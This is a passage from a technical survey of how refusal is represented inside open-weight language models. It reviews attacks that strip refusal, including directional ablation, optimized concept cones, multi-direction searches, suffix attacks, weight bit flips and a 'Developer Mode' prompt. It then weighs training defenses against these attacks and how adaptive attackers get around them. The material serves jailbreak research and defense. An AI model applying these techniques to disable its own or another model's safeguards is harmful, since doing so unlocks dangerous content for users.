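Other prompt attacks use features without this kind of comparison. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) finds clusters of features associated with successful attacks and uses them to guide the rewriting of a harmful prompt. Das and colleagues ran a short suffix search that optimizes SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. This search appears to be the baseline for which 26 of 265 replies received the highest harm rating. Their own feature groups produced at most 17 such replies, but covered fewer prompts. No known prompt attack based on sparse features beats the refusal direction on the model used for the search.

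Features are also harder to use. A feature's strength depends on the encoder's nonlinear function $\sigma$, so an attacker cannot change it with a simple edit to the weights, like the one that removes the refusal direction. The attacker has to keep running the SAE alongside the model. The attack also requires an SAE or transcoder that has already been trained for that model. Kim and colleagues could extend their tests to only two more models because no others had a suitable transcoder available.

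## Whether refusal is one direction

Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. But the statement that refusal is one direction can mean three different things:

- Removing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing.
- The model represents refusal along that direction and nowhere else.
- The direction stands for refusing, and not for harmfulness or something else that leads to a refusal.

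Ablation shows that removing one direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. If refusal depends on two directions in sequence, removing either one stops it, so an experiment that removes only one can't reveal the other. Ablation is evidence against a complete second route to refusal that bypasses the direction, because a model with such a route would have kept refusing. It can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

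### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that work. Instead of averaging activations, they start from a random vector $r$ and improve it by gradient descent on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\!\left(f_{-r}(p_{\text{harm}}),\, t_{\text{answer}}\right) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\!\left(f_{+r}(p_{\text{safe}}),\, t_{\text{refusal}}\right) + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(f_{-r}(p_{\text{safe}}),\, f(p_{\text{safe}})\right).$$

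Here $f_{-r}$ is the model with $r$ ablated, $f_{+r}$ is the model with $r$ added, and CE is the cross-entropy loss on the target text $t$. The first two terms reward a vector that produces harmful answers when ablated and refusals when added, and the last term penalizes side effects on harmless prompts.

The optimized vectors jailbreak models about as well as the difference in means and damage them less. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating the optimized vector lowered it to 56.7%. Averaged over seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller with the optimized vectors.

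Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of working directions. A concept cone contains every combination of some basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to each other, with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The search adjusts the basis until vectors sampled from anywhere in the cone have a low loss. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 vectors from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest vectors in the cone became less effective, though their effectiveness declined more slowly in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

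A cone alone doesn't prove that a model represents refusal in several dimensions. For example, a model with two-dimensional activations could refuse whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 8. If a harmful prompt is at $(6, 6)$, ablating $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 6)$, which adds up to 6, so the model complies. Ablating $(0, 1)$ leaves the same total, and ablating any direction between them leaves less, such as 0.24 for $(0.6, 0.8)$. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, but whether the model refuses depends only on the sum of the coordinates, which is a single number.

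### Independent directions

Two directions $r$ and $v$ can be at right angles without being independent. Ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs may contain less of $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

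They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the normal activation at layer $l$ and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ for the activation when $v$ is ablated throughout. Then $r$ and $v$ are independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v).$$

Adding a penalty for violating this condition produced several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each jailbroke the model much more often than a random direction did, although those found later in the search tended to be weaker.

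On Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional independent direction raised the jailbreak success rate, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers gave no such gain, so removing more directions isn't enough by itself. Prompts can also suppress at least one of the independent directions. GCG suffixes optimized to suppress the first one jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did.

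This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, but the directions may be less separate than they look. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all of them toward the same target answers, which the model had written with its difference-in-means direction ablated. They acknowledge that sharing targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They also enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt, so the directions might still interact at other tokens.

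### Directions from a self-organizing map

Piras, Mura and colleagues argue in *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) that useful refusal directions are closely related, so a search should not force them to be at right angles. They keep the average activation on harmless prompts but replace the average on harmful prompts with 16 points spread over the region where the harmful prompts' activations lie.

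A self-organizing map places the points. It arranges them in a grid, here four by four, and shows them one activation $x$ at a time. Each point $w_i$ moves toward $x$ by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\theta(i^{*}, i)\,(x - w_i),$$

where $i^{*}$ is the point closest to $x$ and $\theta$ is largest for that point and smaller for points farther away in the grid. The step size $\alpha$ shrinks over time. Each point settles in a different part of the harmful region, and subtracting the harmless average $\nu$ gives its direction, $r_i = w_i - \nu$.

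With a single point, the method reduces to the difference in means. If the step size for the $t$-th activation is $1/t$, the point is the running average of the activations, so after one pass it equals the average activation on harmful prompts.

A search then ablates sets of two to seven directions and keeps the set that produces the most harmful answers on a validation set. The table shows success rates in percent on 159 HarmBench requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. The optimized vector comes from the method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

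| Model | Difference in means | One optimized vector | Two map directions | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 |

Some of the larger gains reflect a weak baseline more than the number of directions. On Gemma 2 9B, one optimized vector reached 91.8%, so the baseline was weak because its vector was poor. On Llama-2 7B, Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported. On Llama-3, the 15.1% is far below the 94% that Huang and colleagues obtained by ablating one direction, although they used easier requests and a different judge.

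The comparison also favors the map directions, because a search of 128 or 512 trials per setting chose them using the judge's verdicts. The difference in means had no such search. Piras and colleagues did not report results for the best single direction out of the 16, which would have separated the benefit of searching from the benefit of ablating more than one direction.

While evaluating defenses, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, later ran both attacks on an unmodified Qwen2.5 7B and found the opposite ranking. Ablating the difference in means gave an average harm score of 0.80, and the self-organizing-map attack gave 0.20. Their requests, judge and way of choosing the layer all differed from the earlier test's, so this doesn't refute the original figures, but the self-organizing-map attack's advantage evidently depends on how someone runs it.

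The map directions overlap one another and the difference in means, so ablating them one after another removes less than the full space they span. For example, ablating $(0.6, 0.8)$ turns $(5, 10)$ into $(-1.6, 1.2)$. Ablating $(1, 0)$ next leaves $(0, 1.2)$, which again has a component of 0.96 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction ablated first.

On Llama-2 7B, ablating seven directions together reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts from 8.82 to 2.18, and the average distance of harmful prompts from their own center from 5.85 to 1.25. Piras and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a curved region that one direction can't cover. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the edit removes much of the information that distinguishes one harmful request from another, whether or not that information is about refusal.

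### Separate codes for harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate question, what the refusal direction represents. It compares activations at the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply. Leaving out the template tokens after the request lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Llama-2 7B's from 100% to 85.3%.

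Ordinary examples can't show what each position represents, because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the mistakes, meaning harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For an activation $h$ they computed

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

which is positive when $h$ is closer to the average refused harmful request. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests scored positive and refused harmless ones negative, so the activations followed harmfulness. At the last template token, the pattern generally reversed and the activations followed the model's decision, though in Llama-2 only in the later layers.

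The difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity is only about 0.1 on Llama-2. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

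To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a request and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

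This is strong evidence because steering along the harmfulness direction makes the model decline an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful. We would expect both replies if the direction changes the model's judgment of the request. Steering along the refusal direction seems to make the model produce words of refusal whatever the question.

Arditi and colleagues also took their vector from the template tokens, so it is probably closer to a refusal signal than a harmfulness signal. It may still contain some of both, since it also separates harmful from harmless text in base models.

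Jailbreaks differ in which signal they suppress. Zhao and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken each model and measured how often the harmfulness signal, averaged over the layers, still marked them as harmful. The table shows the percentages.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewording | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
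| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

A GCG suffix usually suppresses refusal without removing the model's recognition of harm, whereas persuasion more often makes the request look harmless. This difference would reconcile apparently conflicting earlier results on whether suffixes hide a request's harmfulness. Yeo and colleagues found a similar split using sparse features.

### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

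Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lacking information or an ability, or mistaking an innocent request for a dangerous one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal on Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B.

On Gemma, refusal directions for different kinds of prompts typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs are almost at right angles. Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind have similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

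Yet adding any of the 11 directions has much the same effect. On Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on requests the model should refuse and at least 93% on benign ones. The paper concludes that the directions act as a single control, mainly over whether the model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it refuses. Steering Gemma with the direction for unsupported requests made every refusal cite the model's limitations, while several safety directions made every refusal cite harm or ethics. On the other two models, the reasons given for refusing matched the direction less closely.

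Similarities of around 0.5 are compatible with a large common part. Suppose each direction is a shared vector of length one plus a specific vector of length one, all at right angles. Each direction then has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the cosine between any two is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

Adding either direction supplies the same amount of the component they share. Sparse autoencoder features also overlap across kinds of refusal. Of the 1,000 features most associated with each of 11 kinds, about 880 appeared in all 11 lists. However, some overlap was inevitable because most of the lists used the same benign prompts for comparison.

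The claim of a single control is also best supported at high doses, where the model refuses nearly everything and differences between directions can hardly show. At a lower dose on Llama-3, over-refusal was between 30% and 34% for all 11 directions, but correct refusals ranged from 46% with the direction for incomplete requests to 60% with two safety directions. The direction for incomplete requests also had almost no effect on Qwen. The trade-offs are similar across directions, but safety directions seem somewhat better at making the model refuse the right requests.

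### Cases that one signal does not explain

The refusal direction does not fully determine whether a model refuses, since a model can be jailbroken with little change in how strongly it shows that direction. Researchers have made chat models comply by flipping 5 to 25 bits in their weights. One altered model, a Vicuna 13B, answered about 91% of harmful requests, but its activations on those requests were almost as similar to the refusal direction as the original model's. GCG lowered this similarity, and directional ablation reduced it to zero.

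The altered model still produced the refusal signal, but the signal no longer led it to refuse. The researchers suggest that the flipped bits may strengthen activations associated with answering. The bit flips might also break a later step that turns the signal into a written refusal. So the direction could still be necessary for refusal in the original model, but its presence doesn't guarantee a refusal. A monitor that tracked only this direction would miss the change. The researchers measured similarity in one model, at the last token of the prompt, so the result doesn't show how common this is.

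Jailbreaks can work in different ways, which is another reason to doubt a single explanation. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) take one successful jailbreak at a time and look for the fewest internal changes that make the model refuse again. They run the model on the original request, which it refuses, and on the jailbreak version, then match up the tokens in the two prompts. They then copy small parts of the original's activations into the jailbreak's, each at one token and along one sparse feature's direction.

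To choose a change, they estimate how much it would bring the jailbreak's first-word probabilities $p_j$ closer to the original's, $p_o$. For token $i$ and feature direction $v$, the estimate is

$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\right]\left[(h_{o,i} - h_{j,i})^{\top} v\right],$$

where $h_{o,i}$ and $h_{j,i}$ are the activations of the matched tokens. The first bracket is how quickly the gap changes along $v$, and the second is the size of the proposed step. The program makes the change with the most negative value, recomputes the estimates, and repeats.

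On Llama-3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore refusal. Methods adapted from Yeo and colleagues and from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* often failed even after 20 changes. In one case, where the jailbreak prompt told the model it was in a "Developer Mode", two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature for harmless requests to write code. The jailbreak may therefore have worked partly by making the request resemble ordinary programming.

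The comparison shows that targeted changes work better than broad ones, but it doesn't rule out a common refusal signal. Kumar and Ahuja found that the targeted changes worked better because they chose individual tokens and updated the estimates after each change. They counted a refusal as restored when the first word matched, and they could not interpret every feature. In a five-change explanation of the same jailbreak, the last change strengthened a feature for generally harmless questions.

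In their results on Llama, the important changes in early layers were mostly at tokens in the user's request. In middle layers, these changes shifted toward the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. This suggests that different jailbreaks may alter different concepts early on and still converge on a similar signal later.

### When one direction is enough for an attack

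For plain harmful requests to an open model without special defenses, one direction is usually enough if the attacker chooses it well. Using more directions raised the success rate on Qwen 7B only from 81.1% to 88.1% and required hundreds of trials with a judge.

How well ablating a single direction stops refusals depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablating a direction computed from one kind of refusal often stopped few refusals on a mixed set of requests. On Gemma, none of the 11 directions stopped more than 14.1% of them. A direction computed from prompts of all 11 kinds stopped 81.1% on Gemma, 69.5% on Llama-3 and 87.1% on Qwen. Because this mixed direction is a single vector, the weak results from the narrower directions don't show that an attacker needs several.

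The same work reports that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. The near-elimination is hard to reconcile with the weak results for single directions on the mixed set. The remaining refusals matter little to an attacker, since removing them wouldn't give the model a missing document or an ability it lacks.

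Explicit safety instructions are a bigger obstacle. With Llama-2 7B's default system prompt in place, Piras and colleagues had a success rate of 0% using one direction, 7.5% using two, 45.9% using four and 59.1% using seven. Using more directions apparently removed some of the system prompt's contribution to refusal, although an attacker with the weights can delete the prompt.

Training that changes the geometry of a model's activations is harder to get around. On a version of Mistral 7B hardened with circuit breakers, ablating one direction succeeded on 5.0% of requests, while ablating the best set of map directions succeeded on 25.8%.

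## Defenses that train against these attacks

A developer who releases a model's weights cannot stop people from editing them, but can change the model beforehand so that the edit fails. Several recent defenses train the model to refuse without its refusal direction, or make that direction harder to estimate. Most resist ordinary ablation on at least some models. They do worse when the attacker adapts to the defense, and there is no good evidence that any of them stops an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples.

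### Refusing without the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and co-workers introduced in 2024, removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction as training goes on. *Beyond Surface Alignment* introduced a related method, DeepRefusal, which computes the direction once and then removes it at random. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the activation becomes

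$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h,$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the setting its developers chose, a given layer loses the direction at a given token a quarter of the time. The training target is still a refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse when the usual signal is missing at unpredictable places.

Some training examples also start the reply with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to switch to a refusal. This prepares the model for prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of its reply. Training takes about 45 minutes on one A100.

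Circuit breakers, which Zou and co-workers introduced in 2024, target the harmful answer instead of the refusal. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* explains that this training pushes the model's activations on harmful content toward right angles with the original model's activations on that content. The model then tends to produce gibberish when it starts a harmful answer, so removing its refusals should not be enough to get a harmful answer from it.

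*Beyond Surface Alignment* compares the two defenses. The table shows attack success rates in percent. One ablation attack uses a direction computed on the defended model, and the other uses one computed on the original model.

| Model | Defense | Ablation, defended model's direction | Ablation, original model's direction | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 92.5 | 92.5 | 24.0 | 86.8 |
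| Llama-3 8B | Circuit breakers | 1.2 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | None | 90.4 | 90.4 | 34.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | Circuit breakers | 66.0 | 7.9 | 24.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | DeepRefusal | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 78.9 | 78.9 | 46.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Circuit breakers | 39.5 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

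DeepRefusal defends Llama-3 and Gemma very well. On Llama-2, the original refusal direction no longer works, but a newly computed one still jailbreaks the model 36.9% of the time. Training apparently removed the model's dependence on the old direction but left it partly dependent on another.

The pattern reverses with circuit breakers on Llama-3. A newly computed direction is useless, but the original one works on 48% of requests. Huang and colleagues got 94% with the same combination on an easier set. The hardened model still depends on the old direction, even though a difference in means no longer finds it. An attacker can try both directions, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

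DeepRefusal also resisted attacks that compute the refusal direction in other ways. On Llama-3, attacks using the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues and Xu and colleagues succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. The tests did not include the self-organizing-map attack, which ablates up to seven directions.

The protection depends heavily on $p$. At $p = 0.3$, where only 9% of activations lose the direction, ablation still worked on 73.5% of requests to Llama-3. At $p = 0.5$, it worked on 3.3% (the main results give 0.2% for the same setting, and the difference is unexplained). Higher values also make the model refuse more harmless prompts that sound sensitive, from 23.5% at $p = 0.3$ to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

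DeepRefusal has other weaknesses. CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task, still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.2% on Llama-3. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, although ordinary refusal training on the same data had already lowered it to 6.27.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time. The paper says the recomputed direction was too unstable. But prefilling attacks also succeeded 76.2% of the time against this version, almost as often as against a version trained without prefilled examples (83.7%). Something other than the direction may have gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence against ReFAT.

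It is hard to judge how much circuit breakers reduce a model's general capabilities. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that they cut Llama-3's GSM8K math score from 75.4% to 42.8%. However, it lists the same GSM8K and MMLU scores for Llama-3 and Mistral with circuit breakers. Those scores are close to the original Mistral's, so the Llama-3 entries are probably a copying error.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* found that circuit breakers reduced fluency to nearly zero on three of four models, but it rated replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are expected to produce gibberish. Giving users nonsense instead of a clear refusal is a drawback, but this result doesn't show that circuit breakers worsen ordinary replies.

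### More varied refusals

Extended-refusal training (Abu Shairah and co-workers, 2025) spreads a refusal over many tokens, so less of the refusal depends on its opening words. Brugere and colleagues report that its developers tested it against one ablation attack on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its performance against an attacker who adapts to it is unknown.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests why uniform openings make refusal easy to remove. Suppose that a model is learning to begin its reply to prompt $i$ with the token $r_i$. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

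$$g_i = W p_i - w_{r_i},$$

where $p_i$ holds the model's current probabilities for the next token, $W$ is the matrix that converts activations into token scores, and $w_{r_i}$ is the column of $W$ for the desired token. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same vector $-w_{\text{I}}$. Training then pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same direction, which an attacker can find by averaging.

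To measure how concentrated these pushes are, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and computes its stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2},$$

the matrix's total squared size divided by its squared size along its strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 when all rows lie on one line and higher when they spread out. For a matrix that records only which token each refusal starts with, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. Four equally common openings give a stable rank of 4. But if half of the refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the other half is.

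Labunets trained OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each run used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens and stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more opening tokens, the stable rank of the change in activations rose, and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals.

Training on varied refusals is promising because they take almost no effort to write. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the runs needed different numbers of training steps, which also affects how well ablation works. Labunets tested only single-vector ablation and thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defense. If refusal is spread over several directions, an attacker can try to remove more than one.

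### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal direction in place and mislead the attacker about where it is. They take over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. Each of these neurons measures the amount $a$ of the refusal direction in its input and adds

$$s\,\beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the residual stream. Here $u$ is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The output is close to zero when $a$ is strongly negative and grows roughly with $a^2$ when $a$ is large, so harmful prompts produce far more of the decoy than harmless ones.

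Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation represents refusal, and harmful prompts exceed harmless ones by 7 units on it. The decoy adds a difference of 24 units on the second coordinate. The attacker measures a difference in means of $(7, 24)$ and ablates the unit vector $\hat{d} = (0.28, 0.96)$. If a later layer writes 10 units of refusal, $(10, 0)$, ablation turns this into about $(9.2, -2.7)$. Most of the refusal signal remains because the ablated direction lies mostly along the decoy coordinate.

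On Llama-3 8B, this defense cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate was below 10% on all six model families tested. It reduced Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. Each optimization run takes about two minutes on one A100, far less than fine-tuning, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the decoys. This attacker ablates the first estimated direction, computes a new difference in means while that ablation is active, and repeats, keeping every direction found so far. The attack's success rate on Llama-3 then rose back to 65%. It was slightly lower, at 58%, against the best of the trained defenses they compared, so this weakness isn't specific to decoys.

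Spreading the decoy signal over more directions forces the attacker to remove more of them, but it also weakens each decoy if the total strength stays the same. The defense works only if attackers never obtain the original model, because they could edit that one instead, so it can't protect models that are already public.

### Making the direction uninformative

INSEP, the defense by Brugere and colleagues, trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would compute. If $p$ is the dot product of an activation with the difference-in-means direction, the separability of harmful prompts $U$ and harmless prompts $S$ at one layer is

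$$d = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}.$$

If the averages are 6 and 1 and the variances 2 and 3, then $d = 25/5 = 5$. Halving every activation gives $6.25/1.25$, which is also 5, so the model can't lower $d$ just by shrinking its activations.

At each training step, a search picks the half of a batch in which the two groups are easiest to separate, and the model learns to reduce $d$ on those prompts. Other loss terms preserve its refusals and ordinary answers and train it to refuse after a prefilled opening. Training recomputes the direction at every step, as an adaptive attacker would.

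On Llama-3.2 1B, the difference in means ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. After training, a better linear classifier did so 99.9% of the time, so the model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. But ablating that classifier's direction didn't jailbreak the defended model either. Evidently a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly without being the one that makes the model refuse.

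Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. Low harm can also come from a broken model, so they calculated an overall score,

$$(1 - H)\times\min(C, D, 1 - O)\times\min\left(1, \frac{M}{M_0}\right),$$

where $H$ is average harm, $C$ the share of coherent replies, $D$ the share that address the question and $O$ the share of harmless prompts refused. $M$ and $M_0$ are the MMLU scores with and without the defense. The table shows average harm under four attacks, and the overall score.

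| Defense | Ablation | Self-organizing map | Heretic | Prefilling | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.469 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.799 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.556 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.517 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.391 |
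| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.378 |

ART trains the model against a simulated ablation at its most vulnerable layer, while latent adversarial training uses general disturbances to the activations. AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random aliases that later parts of the model can read. AMRA's low harm scores are misleading because it often damaged the model. After AMRA training, only 17% of Gemma-2 2B's replies addressed the question. Latent adversarial training had a similar problem on Llama-3.2 1B, where it almost eliminated harmful answers but also made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts.

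Part of INSEP's lead comes from how the other defenses were tuned. Brugere and colleagues ran those defenses with their published default settings, which mostly came from tests on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the score for circuit breakers rose from 0.459 to 0.763, much closer to INSEP's 0.864.

Poor settings may also explain why ReFAT did worse than no defense, since Muhamed and colleagues list it among the defenses that preserve refusal under ordinary ablation. INSEP and ART were also the only methods in the comparison that trained on prefilled replies.

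INSEP is weaker against an attacker who searches for the best place to read the direction. The standard version protects only the last token of the prompt. When attackers on Llama-3.2 1B could choose among the last five tokens, the worst-case harm was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered the defended model's worst-case harm to 0.133.

Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who, like Wollschläger and colleagues, optimizes a new direction on the defended model, and their comparison includes no suffix attacks. INSEP also gives almost no protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the defended model had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. Circuit breakers had the lowest score of the seven defenses, at 0.705.

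### Corrupting the answers instead

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. The defended model behaves normally until someone ablates its refusal direction. It then answers hazardous requests fluently, but often with an error in some essential detail that makes the procedure fail.

To create this behavior, Russinovich trains the model in two states at once. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model, $\pi_{\mathcal{A}(\theta)}$ the same model under simulated ablation, and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the original. The first-stage loss is

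$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_{\mathcal{A}(\theta)}(\tilde{d} \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(\rho \mid x)\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0})\right].$$

The first term trains the ablated model to give a false answer $\tilde{d}$, the second trains the unmodified model to keep its refusal $\rho$, and the third keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. A second stage samples answers from the ablated model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones.

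A controlled experiment shows that training can make a behavior depend on whether a model has been ablated. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to output a harmless marker phrase, either under simulated ablation or without it. The model trained under simulated ablation produced the phrase in 0.55% of replies before real ablation and 99.98% after. The model trained without it produced the phrase in 78.3% of replies before ablation and 0.14% after.

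Russinovich then tested the full defense on eight models, using chemical and biological hazards. On seven of them, a language-model judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of the answers obtained after an attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defense. The defense failed on Qwen3.5-9B, where the judge found a fatal flaw in only 20% of answers.

An attacker can compare repeated answers even when many of them contain errors. Combining 64 answers to each request recovered a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defense is therefore weak on Qwen3.5-27B, even though about half of that model's individual answers contained a fatal flaw. These figures come from only 24 requests per model.

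Fine-tuning can also undo some of the corruption, depending on the training data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on harmless data reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the answers became vaguer, not more accurate. Fine-tuning on unchecked answers from another model reduced that share to 30% and raised the share of correct details from 16% to 38%, compared with 53% for the undefended model.

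Fool's Gold doesn't affect jailbreaks that use only a prompt, because the model is still in its normal state. Like decoys, it also requires that the original model never become public. Another risk is that people may use a modified copy without knowing that it gives false answers. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended model's outputs contained an error that could make the result more dangerous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from the undefended model.

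### Using sparse features while the model runs

A provider that keeps its weights private can protect a model by changing its activations at run time, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without this defense. Brugere and colleagues note that researchers have also evaded detectors that read a model's internal representations.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened refusal in Phi-3 Mini through one SAE feature. They started with the features that were active while the model refused a single standard harmful request, tried amplifying each, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals. They then clamped it, which means holding its strength at a constant $c$:

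$$x' = x + (c - a_j)\,d_j.$$

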